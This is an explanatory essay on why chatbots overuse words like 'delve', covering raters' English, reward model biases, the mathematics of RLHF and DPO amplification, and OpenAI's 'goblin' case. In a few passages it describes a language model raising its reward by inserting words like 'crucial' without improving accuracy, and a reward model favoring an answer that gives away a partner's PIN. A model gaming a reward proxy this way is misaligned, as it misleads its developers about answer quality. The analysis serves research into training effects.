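Linguists usually recognize Nigerian English by other features. The checklist in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) includes words from Nigerian languages, such as "oga" for "master", plurals like "furnitures", and sentences like "He did not went". In the argument with Graham, the editor Wale Lawal wrote that the most exciting thing about Nigerian English was its invented words, such as "razz", rather than its love of big words. None of these features is on the list of words that ChatGPT overuses in abstracts.

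The absence of features such as "furnitures" from models' writing doesn't prove much about raters, who can only choose among the answers they see. It is stronger evidence against the idea that Nigerian workers wrote the examples, but OpenAI screened its contractors for their writing, and skilled writers would probably leave such features out of a formal answer.

Several Nigerians attributed their vocabulary to how they had learned English. One person wrote that people from countries where English was not the spoken language use many "written-first" words. Stephanie Busari, an editor at CNN, said that people who learn English as a second language tend to speak it more formally, and that people in Britain had made fun of her for using big words. Oluyomi Ojo, the founder of a printing company, said the difference arises because Americans "write as they speak". Graham had made a similar point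 when he complained that people use these words only in writing.

In *Delving Into Reader's Digest*, the linguist and writer Kọ́lá Túbọ̀sún describes growing up in Ìbàdàn with his father's old copies of the magazine, which had a regular vocabulary-building puzzle column. He guesses that the column is one reason Nigerians write "delve" instead of "dive" and "panacea" instead of "solution". He calls this conjecture, but if he is even partly right, Nigerians got "delve" from a magazine that was also sold in Britain. He adds that such words could sound a little stiff in conversation, but listeners took the awkwardness as a sign of learning.

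Raters would not need to come from any particular country to share a register. A Filipino graduate, a Nigerian one and an American one may all have learned at school that serious writing uses words like "crucial" and "intricate". Each might then choose the more formal of two answers, especially if they believe the client wants polished English. Ugwuanyi cites interviews with data workers from India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines, Nigeria and the United States, who felt that strict quality rules based on Western norms kept their own English out of the work. These workers may rate answers by what they think an American company considers good English.

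### Dialects that reward models disfavor

The evidence mostly suggests that reward models are not generous towards non-standard English, although we might expect them to be if they simply absorbed raters' dialects. That evidence comes from a different dialect, African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that Black people in the United States and Canada speak. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on AAL. They took 1,843 requests from RewardBench, which pairs each request with a better and a worse answer, and used rule-based software to convert all the texts into AAL.

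The reward models identified the better answer less often in AAL, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. For example, one model correctly favored a refusal to "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but favored an answer that gave a PIN when the request was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 reward models also scored the original answers higher than the AAL versions. The lower scores could reflect clumsy text as much as dialect, since AAL-speaking students had rated one part of the software only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs that people had written or translated, six reward models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the AAL version higher, and two showed no significant difference. These pairs lacked the request that reward models normally receive, so it is hard to know which result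 to trust more.

Mire and colleagues also cite a study by Ryan and colleagues (2024), which found that preference training affects different global varieties of English unequally. None of this work tests the words that models overuse, but a reward model could easily favor formal vocabulary while penalizing non-standard grammar. That combination would make more sense if raters were choosing what they considered good standard English than if they were choosing the English closest to what they speak at home.

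### Age and expertise

Raters differ from other readers by region, and they also tend to be young. Juzek and Ward suggest that their age could explain some of their preferences. If younger people were leading the rise that had begun before ChatGPT in the use of the 21 words, models trained on their choices would speed it up, and older readers would find the result strange.

The suggestion fits the ages in OpenAI's survey, but little other evidence supports it. The rise in PubMed shows that scientists were using the words more, but not which scientists. The participants in both rating experiments were around 30 on average, and Juzek and Ward leave the question of whether age plays a role to future research. In the PRISM dataset, age made no significant difference to the preference for a less conversational tone. That is a reason not to assume that young people have different tastes, although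 tone is not the same as vocabulary.

Raters' expertise could matter more. The InstructGPT contractors were well educated, but well-educated people are not necessarily good judges of prose. In Wu and Aji's study, experts and online workers rated answers differently, which shows that the choice of raters can change which answer is rated higher. The study did not test whether trained writers would favour different words.

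Using editors as raters could either discourage or encourage the overused words. Editors learn to cut words that add nothing, and those who recognize chatbot text easily might mark an answer down for "delve". But a proofreader who has spent years correcting informal English might prefer formal words even more than other people do. If companies are hiring more editors, as the Mindrift advertisements suggest, that could be one reason some of the best-known chatbot words have faded, but no developer has published the data needed to check this.

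### How to separate the explanations

Both of Juzek and Ward's experiments recruited young people from the Global South, most of them presumably without training as editors, and gave them all the same task. Any preference they found could therefore come from the participants' region, age or lack of editorial training, or from the task itself. To separate these causes, researchers would have to show the same pairs of texts to people in several countries, such as Nigeria, India, the Philippines, Britain and the United States. Each country's group would need younger and older people, and both professional editors and ordinary readers. Researchers could not assign people to a country or an age, but they could randomly give half of each group a short time limit to measure how much the preference depends on haste.

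The texts in each pair should differ by a single word. Some of these words should be more common in one of the countries, according to a large corpus, and others should be equally formal everywhere. If the regional hypothesis is right, Nigerians and Indians should each prefer the words that are used more in their own country. If raters just like formal English, every group should prefer roughly the same words. Participants could also write a short business email before they start, so that researchers could check whether people choose the words they use themselves.

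Such a study would have to be large. Suppose people in one country choose the overused word 52.4% of the time, as in the 2025 experiment, and people in another have no preference. To detect that difference four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about

$$2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times \left(\frac{2.8}{0.024}\right)^2 \approx 6{,}800$$

ratings from each country, even if all ratings were independent. At 20 ratings per person, that is 340 people in each country, or about 640 if the researchers have to exclude as many as Juzek and Ward did. Splitting each country further by age, expertise and time limit would multiply these numbers.

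An easier first step might be to use PRISM, which already records where people come from and which answers they chose. But its 1,500 participants average only 20 per country, so researchers could at best compare whole continents.

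## How a slight preference becomes a large difference in frequency

In Juzek and Ward's 2025 experiment, participants chose the abstract with more of Llama's new vocabulary 52.4% of the time. One of those words, "nuanced", was about 84 times as common in the instruct model's text as in the base model's. A slight preference can cause a large change in frequency because, in the equations behind preference training, a difference in preference becomes an exponent. The size of the change depends heavily on beta, the weight of the KL penalty.

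### From choices to rewards

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. It gives each answer a single number, its reward. If $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$ are the rewards of two answers to the request $x$, then the chance that a rater prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}.$$

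This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The Elo ratings that Wu and Aji used follow the same model on a different scale, where 400 points correspond to a reward difference of about 2.3.

Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives the raters' actual choices as high a probability as possible. If raters choose $A$ over $B$ 52.4% of the time, the difference in reward that fits best is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(0.524/0.476) \approx 0.096$. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a request would leave all the predicted choices unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between rewards.

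### The optimum under a KL penalty

RLHF then trains the language model to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to request $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the same probability in a fixed reference model, normally the model before preference training. The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The KL divergence in the second term is the average of $\ln(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ over those answers. It is zero if the model has not changed from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how much each unit of divergence lowers the total.

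To find the optimum, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from answer $B$ to answer $A$. Per unit of probability moved, the average reward rises by $r(x,A)-r(x,B)$, and the penalty rises by

$$\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(A|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A|x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(B|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B|x)}\right).$$

At the optimum no such move can help, so the two amounts must be equal. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A|x)}{\pi^*(B|x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B|x)}\;e^{(r(x,A)-r(x,B))/\beta},$$

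where $\pi^*$ is the optimal model. The odds of $A$ against $B$ are the original odds multiplied by an exponential of the reward difference, and $\beta$ divides that difference. Since this holds for every pair of answers, the whole solution is

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train toward this optimum without fitting a reward model first. Solving the last equation for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\ln(\pi^*(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))+\beta\ln Z(x)$. The final term is the same for all answers to one request, so it disappears when we subtract one reward from another. The Bradley-Terry formula then contains only probabilities that the language model can calculate:

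$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(A|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A|x)}+\beta\ln\frac{\pi(B|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B|x)}\right)}.$$

DPO adjusts $\pi$ so that this formula fits the recorded choices. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, it would reach the same $\pi^*$ as RLHF. With limited data it can overshoot, because most pairs have only one label. A single label records which answer won but not that its chance of winning was only 52.4%, so the fit to that pair keeps improving as $\pi$ makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other.

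### What a 52.4% preference could produce

Putting the reward difference of 0.096 into the equation for the odds gives the middle column below. The last column works backward from the 84-fold rise in "nuanced". At a beta of 0.1, for example, that rise needs a reward difference of $0.1\times\ln 84\approx 0.44$, which corresponds to a preference of about 61%.

| Beta | Rise in odds from a 52.4% preference | Preference needed for an 84-fold rise |
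|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 times | 61% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 times | 55.5% |
| 0.01 | about 15,000 times | 51.1% |

These settings are realistic. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a study of formatting, used a KL coefficient of 0.1 for DPO and an initial 0.01 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. But the effect of a published beta depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta. A beta of 0.01 therefore leads to a 15,000-fold rise only if the rewards are on the Bradley-Terry scale.

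While a word is rare, its frequency grows almost as fast as its odds, but once it is common, its frequency grows more slowly because it can't exceed 100%. Suppose the starting model writes "delves" in one abstract out of 5,000, and raters prefer abstracts with the word 52.4% of the time. At the optimum, the word would appear in about one abstract in 1,900 with a beta of 0.1, one in 730 with a beta of 0.05, and three in four with a beta of 0.01.

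The KL penalty does little to stop this, because rare words contribute little to the total divergence. Raising a word from one abstract in 5,000 to 84 in 5,000 adds about 0.06 to the divergence, while raising a word from 40% of abstracts to 80% adds about 0.33. A developer who monitored only the total would probably miss an 84-fold increase in "delves".

#### Why the real rise could be smaller

The 52.4% is a preference for a text with many of Llama's new words, not for any one of them. Suppose the preferred abstract has five more of these words than the other, and each accounts for a fifth of the reward difference. At a beta of 0.1, each word's odds would rise by only 21%, although the five increases multiply to a factor of 2.6. Juzek and Ward also chose the pairs in the experiment for their large differences in vocabulary, and two ordinary answers to the same request would differ less.

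Participants chose the high-scoring abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced". That is a reward difference of −0.14, so at a beta of 0.1 the calculation predicts that the odds of such abstracts would fall to about a quarter. But Llama's instruct model used the word far more than its base model. Perhaps Meta's raters had not yet come to associate "nuanced" with chatbots, or SFT caused most of the increase. Either way, participants in this experiment did not show the 61% preference that the calculation requires.

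The exponent also magnifies errors in the estimate. The rough confidence interval for the overall preference ran from 49% to 55%. With a beta of 0.1, the low end would reduce the odds by a third and the high end would raise them more than sevenfold.

Real training also stops well before the optimum, and it has few examples of a rare word to learn from. In reinforcement learning, the model can only learn from answers that it writes. A word that appears in one answer out of 5,000 would turn up in about 12 of 60,000 sampled answers, and the other differences between those answers would easily hide a reward of 0.096. A word may therefore have to become reasonably common during an earlier stage, such as SFT, before preference training can make it much more frequent.

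#### Why it could be larger

The calculation assumes that the reference model stays the same. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also ran DPO in three rounds of 20,000 requests each. In each round, the model wrote new answers and a reward model scored them, and the resulting model became the reference for the next round. If every round reached its optimum under the same reward, the factors would multiply. A 2.6-fold rise per round would become 18-fold after three rounds and pass 84-fold in the fifth.

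The results of Zhang, Xiong and colleagues are consistent with such compounding. They had trained the reward model to favor bold type and lists, and the language model used both more after three rounds than after one pass of ordinary DPO with the same number of requests. One round of 20,000 requests produced about as much of this formatting as ordinary DPO did with all 60,000. PPO also produced more than ordinary DPO. They attribute this to the online methods' continual sampling of new answers, which lets training exploit the reward model's biases more efficiently. The changing reference may therefore be only part of the cause.

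### Can a reward model learn such a weak preference?

The reward model has to learn a preference for a word before training can amplify it. A statistician would need about 3,400 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a 52.4% preference. A reward model doesn't run significance tests, but its training data has the same noise, and the two responses in each pair differ in many ways besides the word.

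Some preference datasets are large enough in total. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues examined one, RLHFlow-Preference, that has 700,000 pairs. But "delves" appeared in only about one in 24,000 PubMed abstracts in 2020. At that rate, fewer than 60 of the 1.4 million answers in those pairs would contain it. The reward model could hardly learn a slight preference for the word from so few examples.

A reward model might learn to prefer a whole family of similar words. Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, which already represents similar words in similar ways. If raters slightly favored answers with "crucial", "important" and other common formal words, the reward model might extend that preference to "delves", even if that word rarely appeared in the preference data. This seems likely, but researchers would need to test it with words they had kept out of the preference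 data.

#### An experiment with lists and bold type

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues used formatting instead of words to test how little biased data it takes to shift a reward model. They started with pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated the answers, and removed every sample that contained the formatting they were testing. They then added a few pairs in which both answers were identical except that the preferred one had bold type or a list, and tested each reward model on 200 new pairs of this kind. An unbiased model should pick the formatted answer about half the time.

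| Share of biased pairs added | Formatted answer wins: bold | Formatted answer wins: lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The original dataset had 71,600 pairs before the formatted samples were removed, so 0.14% was at most about 100 pairs. Those pairs were enough to raise the win rate of lists by 20 percentage points.

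This shows that reward models can pick up a superficial feature from very little data, but the added pairs were ideal for teaching it. The formatted answer won every time, and only the formatting could explain why. With a 52.4% preference, it would take about 2,100 pairs to produce 100 more wins than losses, and chance would typically shift that surplus by about 46 in either direction. Bold type and lists are also easy to recognize in any answer, whereas overused words are numerous and individually rare. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with vocabulary, although it would only require pairs that differ in one word.

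They also tested existing models for a bias toward emoji, though they did not add biased pairs for it. Given the same answer with and without emoji, GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with emoji 87% of the time. Among models built on Meta's Llama 3 family, Skywork-Critic chose it 97% of the time and FsfairX only 15%. The choice of reward model can therefore determine whether training encourages or suppresses a habit. This might be one reason companies' models overuse different expressions, although we don't know whether reward models disagree as much about words.

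Removing a feature from the data did not always remove the bias toward it. The reward model trained on data without bold type still preferred bold type in 57.5% of 200 test pairs, though that is only about two standard errors above an even split. But when Zhang, Xiong and colleagues used the reward model trained without added bias for DPO, the language model's answers still contained more bold type and lists than before.

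### How a score for an answer reaches single words

A reward model gives a single score to a whole answer, which the language model produces one token at a time. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, training makes every token in an answer more probable in its context if the answer scores above average, and less probable if it scores below average. PPO refines this by estimating at each token how well the answer is likely to turn out. Over many answers, the effects on a token largely cancel out unless it appears more often in high-scoring answers than in low-scoring ones.

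DPO has a similar effect. It scores an answer by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens and subtracting the same sum for the reference model (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026, *ECHO*). Training can raise this score for the "delves" abstract and lower it for the "explores" abstract by changing the probability of any token in either one.

#### Credit by association

The optimum shows how much a word can gain by appearing in answers that score well for other reasons. Let $c$ be the text so far and $w$ a possible next word. Adding up the optimal probabilities of all the answers that continue with $w$ gives

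$$\frac{\pi^*(w|x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w|x,c)}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\big|\,c,w\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\big|\,c\big]}.$$

The numerator is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the answers that the reference model would write after choosing $w$. The denominator is the same average over all the answers it would write from that point. A word becomes more frequent if the answers that follow it tend to score well, whether or not the word itself affects the score.

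Suppose the reward model adds 0.3 to the score of abstracts that end by explaining why the result matters, and the opening verb doesn't affect the score. The reference model writes this kind of ending for 60% of abstracts that begin "This study delves" and 40% of those that begin "This study explores". At a beta of 0.1, the odds of "delves" relative to "explores" rise by 44%.

But even an enormous reward for the ending could raise the odds by a factor of at most 60/40, a 50% increase, because "explores" also leads to the rewarded ending fairly often. Association within the language model's own writing can raise the odds a hundredfold only if the rewarded quality is at least a hundred times as common after one word as after the other, which seems unlikely for a verb with close synonyms.

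There is no such ceiling if the reward model rewards the word itself. This can happen if most of the good answers in the preference data came from a model that was more accurate and also used "crucial" often. Because "crucial" is easier to detect than accuracy, the reward model may learn to treat the word as a sign of quality. The language model can then raise its score by adding "crucial" to an answer without making the answer more accurate. The amplification formula applies in full, even though raters never preferred the word.

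#### Words that no one preferred

A word can also become more frequent because preference training leaves some of the model's behavior unconstrained. Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to rank four answers about driving situations by how severe the physical consequences would be. The trained model put the best answer first in 99.5% of 600 new lists. But when it generated text, nearly every output degenerated into repetitions of "textt", a token to which the original model had assigned an extremely low probability.

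The researchers traced the collapse to a shift in the model's internal vectors that was almost the same for preferred and rejected answers. In four collapsed models, adding this shift to the original model lowered the scores of both kinds of answer by 15 to 65 units per token but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7. The training objective depends on the gap, so it barely penalized the shift. Of the 17 base models tested, 14 collapsed, including two that cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash".

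This is a poor explanation for "delve". Chatbots use their overused words in fluent sentences, while these models mostly stopped producing usable text. Li and colleagues also used a variant of preference training that pushes harder than ordinary DPO, and ordinary DPO did not cause a collapse in their tests. Their result still shows that a large rise in a word's frequency during preference training need not reflect any preference for the word.

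### Scores for every token

Researchers can also directly measure how a reward model scores individual words. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models by having each one score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma 2.

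Models from the same developer could score tokens very differently. One based on Gemma 2 gave its highest score to "LOVE", and one based on Llama 3.2 gave its highest to "freedom". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while many of the Llama-based model's lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of computer code. Across all ten models, most tokens scored low and a few scored far above average. Optimization depends mainly on these high scores, so a quirk in just a few of them could have a disproportionate effect.

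One such quirk resembles the case of "delve". The Gemma-based model ranked "sonder" above "wonder" and "hope". The writer John Koenig coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. Christian and colleagues also found that it was among the few tokens that scored well as answers for both the best thing ever and the worst thing ever, so its high score can't come only from its meaning. The researchers did not trace the cause, but the word may have scored highly because it appeared in thoughtful or literary answers.

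In general, though, the reward models favored common words. When Christian and colleagues compared scores with word frequencies in English, more common words scored significantly higher in all ten models for the "best thing" question, eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words also tend to be common, which could explain part of this. After they controlled for how positive or negative each word was, the relationship was significant in two, five and eight models, respectively. A general bias toward common words would lower the score of a less common word like "delve".

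Some of these preferences may not come from the raters. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on the same base model tended to agree more with each other, even after accounting for their ranks on a benchmark. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) used the same method and traced differences between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models to the probabilities their base models assigned to words. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. A reward model could therefore favor "intricate" partly because of the text its base model was trained on.

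A one-word answer about the greatest thing ever is very different from a verb in an abstract. A closer test would replace "explores" with "delves into" in thousands of abstracts and record how a reward model's score changes. This would directly measure the reward difference used in the amplification formula, without human participants.

### Do raters prefer familiar text?

Raters may also favor text simply because it is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and relate it to findings in psychology that people tend to like what they have seen before and find easy to process. They use it to explain mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving the same few answers even when many others would be acceptable. In one example, a model was asked five times for a joke about cars and told the same joke about a fork in the road each time.

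They measure how typical an answer is by the probability that a base model gives it, and write the reward as

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)+\epsilon(x).$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how useful the answer really is, $\alpha$ is the strength of the typicality bias, and $\epsilon(x)$ is a noise term that depends only on the request. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

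$$\pi^*(y|x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\cdot e^{(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))/\beta}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The noise term drops out because it is the same for every answer to a request. If several answers are equally useful, their relative probabilities depend only on the power of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With an exponent of 2, an answer that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely. Any positive $\alpha$ therefore sharpens the starting distribution, and a smaller $\beta$ sharpens it more.

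#### The measurements

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness and tested whether the answer to which a base model assigned higher probability also had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates fell to between 0.46 and 0.49. In four other preference datasets, one of them rated by GPT-4 instead of people, the preferred answer was also the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

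This is good evidence that raters' choices correlate with a base model's probabilities, but familiarity may not be the reason. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or relevance, and the clearer, more relevant one should both appeal to raters and have a higher probability under a base model.

A bigger problem is that these estimates can't be put directly into the formula. Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total for the whole answer. At a beta of 0.1, using their $\alpha$ of 0.57 unchanged gives an exponent of 6.7, which would turn a 50-to-1 lead into more than 200 billion to 1. For an answer of 100 tokens, the coefficient on the total is a hundred times smaller, 0.0057, so the exponent is only about 1.06 and the lead would grow to about 62 to 1. The effect is in the same direction, but the measurements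 support much less sharpening than the formula seems to imply.

Actual models vary in this respect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models give answers more diverse than the data they should match. It also cites work in which some model families lost most of their diversity during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and others during direct preference optimization (DPO).

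#### Does typicality bias predict "delve"?

On its own, typicality bias should make "delve" rarer. If the starting model writes "This study explores" 50 times as often as "This study delves", sharpening widens the gap. Typicality bias is a better fit for the blander vocabulary of newer chatbots, such as "significant", "increasingly" and "and", which The Economist found to be overused in 2026. These words were already common, so sharpening could make them even more common.

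Sharpening could still make "delve" more frequent after another cause had made the word common. Typicality depends on the starting model and the context, not on how often a word appears in English overall. If the example answers used for SFT had already made "delves" the most likely verb after "This study", sharpening would make it even more likely. In Parikh's test, SFT did make "serendipity" a favorite, but preference training then made the word rarer.

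A direct preference for "delves" could also overcome the bias toward familiar text. By the formula above, the word gains on "explores" if its advantage in $r_{\text{true}}$ is greater than $\alpha\ln 50$, whatever the value of beta. With an $\alpha$ of 0.57, the advantage would need to be greater than about 2.2, which is a 90% preference between otherwise equal texts. With $\alpha$ adjusted for a 100-token answer, the threshold would be only about 0.022, or a 50.6% preference. The 0.096 advantage from Juzek and Ward's experiment would easily be enough if it were all due to one word, but a fifth of it would fall just short.

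## How a rewarded word spreads

Developers rarely disclose the rewards they train with, so outsiders usually can't check whether a reward made a word more frequent. The main exception is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which traces ChatGPT's overuse of "goblin" to a reward for one optional personality. The word also became more common in answers that the reward was never applied to. Overused words can also spread from one model to another, and from models to people, some of whom may later rate answers.

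### The goblin case

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began to investigate the chatbot's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the rise especially alarming. It gives no absolute frequencies, so both words may still have been rare.

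The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes phrases that users reported, such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins". OpenAI found that the model mentioned the creatures most often to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. This personality had its own system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's request. The prompt described the model as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" that had to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

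Nerdy answers made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as other answers. The prompt explains part of the difference, since a model told to be playful will presumably write more whimsical metaphors. But goblins also seemed to become more common with each new model, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit.

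OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked.

Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that goblins merely came up in tasks with generous scores. But the answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the word itself raised the score. OpenAI doesn't report the size of the score advantage, which determines how far training can raise a word's frequency. It also doesn't describe an otherwise identical training run without this reward. The evidence is still much more direct than anything available for "delve",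 because OpenAI could examine the reward itself.

Human raters may have had no part in that reward. Mother Jones writes that human evaluators ranked playful responses well, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention evaluators. The reward may have come from a reward model trained on people's choices, or from a model that judged how well each answer matched the description of the personality. In the second case, the words could have spread without anyone preferring them. Others can't check OpenAI's account of its own model, because the company hasn't published the necessary data.

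### From the Nerdy personality to other answers

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model wrote with the Nerdy prompt. But during training, the frequency of creature words rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt.

The same relative increase can produce very different absolute increases. Suppose that 78 in 10,000 Nerdy answers contain the word "goblin", compared with one in 10,000 other answers. If both rates triple, the word appears in 156 more of every 10,000 Nerdy answers but only two more of every 10,000 others. Most users would not notice the habit spreading to other answers, even though the rate there had risen by the same proportion.

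This spread is unsurprising because the same network writes both kinds of answer. A change that makes "goblin" more probable after one prompt can easily make it more probable after another. The ordinary KL penalty would do little to prevent the spread while the word was still rare.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested this kind of spread with small open models. They used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning to train each model to include "Goblin" in its answers under a single system prompt. When that prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B used the word in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the other prompts tested. For Llama 3.1-8B, the shares were 60.1% and 50.5%.

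Training under a prompt for a playful mentor had a much narrower effect, with a gap of 62 percentage points between that prompt and the rest. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it adopts without special instructions, and that this persona also influences its answers under other prompts. Training in a context close to the default would change this persona and so spread the habit, while training in a more distant context would mostly change something specific to that context.

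To test this, they compared the models' internal vectors under each of 15 prompts with those under the default prompt, before any training. They did this for four behaviors, including the use of "Goblin". The farther a prompt was from the default, the more closely the trained behavior tended to stay tied to that prompt. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

This result need not conflict with the goblin case, although a playful mentor sounds much like OpenAI's Nerdy personality. Zhao and colleagues measured differences in rates, and by that measure OpenAI's goblins were also concentrated in the Nerdy personality. Earlier training can also weaken the separation between prompts. When the researchers first taught a model to write about goblins without a system prompt and then trained it to flatter users under other prompts, the flattery spread more widely, and the average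 gap between the training prompt and the others fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. ChatGPT goes through many rounds of training, so its personalities may be less separate than those of a model at the start of such an experiment.

Zhao and colleagues also prevented most of the spread by adding a KL penalty that kept the model's answers under the default prompt close to those of the original model. Qwen then used "Goblin" in 61.0% of answers under the helpful-assistant training prompt, but in only 4.5% under other prompts. Mixing the original model's answers into the training data reduced the rate under other prompts to 4.0%. A developer who wants a quirk in only one personality may therefore need to train the model to keep its usual behavior elsewhere, not just withhold the reward there.

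### The loop through training data

A word can spread further if developers reuse a model's answers as training data. OpenAI describes this as a loop with five steps:

1. A reward favors a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers as examples for SFT.
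5. SFT makes the word still more probable.

The fifth step doesn't follow automatically. SFT trains a model to match its examples, so if the examples were a random sample of the model's own answers to the same kinds of requests, the word's frequency should stay about the same. It can rise if developers keep only the highest-rewarded answers, or if they move answers from one context to another. Suppose 5% of a general set of examples came from the Nerdy personality, with its prompt removed, and the rest were ordinary answers. At the rates OpenAI found in ChatGPT, goblins would appear nearly five times as often in that set as in ordinary answers.

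OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data for GPT-5.5, though it doesn't disclose how it assembled that data. It also found that the model overused "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Because the habit extended to several creatures, a filter for a single word would have missed much of it.

GPT-5.5 was released without the Nerdy personality, yet "goblin" and "gremlin" appeared more often in its output than in GPT-5.4's. This is good evidence that a habit can outlast the feature it was rewarded for. It is weaker evidence that SFT examples carried the habit over, because GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI had found the cause and may still have included the Nerdy reward.

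*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) provides separate evidence that models pick up accidental patterns from SFT data. It examines training sets that developers assemble from many sources, each with its own purpose. In one case, examples that rejected false claims led a model to reject true ones as well. Removing those examples made this less common, as did adding examples that accepted true claims.

OpenAI made a similar change to its data, filtering out training examples that contained creature words, and removed the reward that favored those words. It had also retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after which ChatGPT mentioned goblins less often. Some of that drop came directly from removing the personality, which had produced two thirds of the mentions. OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained entirely after these changes, so it's unclear how well the new reward and data worked.

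For GPT-5.5, OpenAI had to rely on an instruction in Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The public learned of this when OpenAI posted the system prompt on the code-sharing site GitHub. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared in the prompt twice. It suppressed the habit without removing it from the model, and OpenAI published a command that deletes the instruction for users who wanted the creatures back.

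### From one model to another

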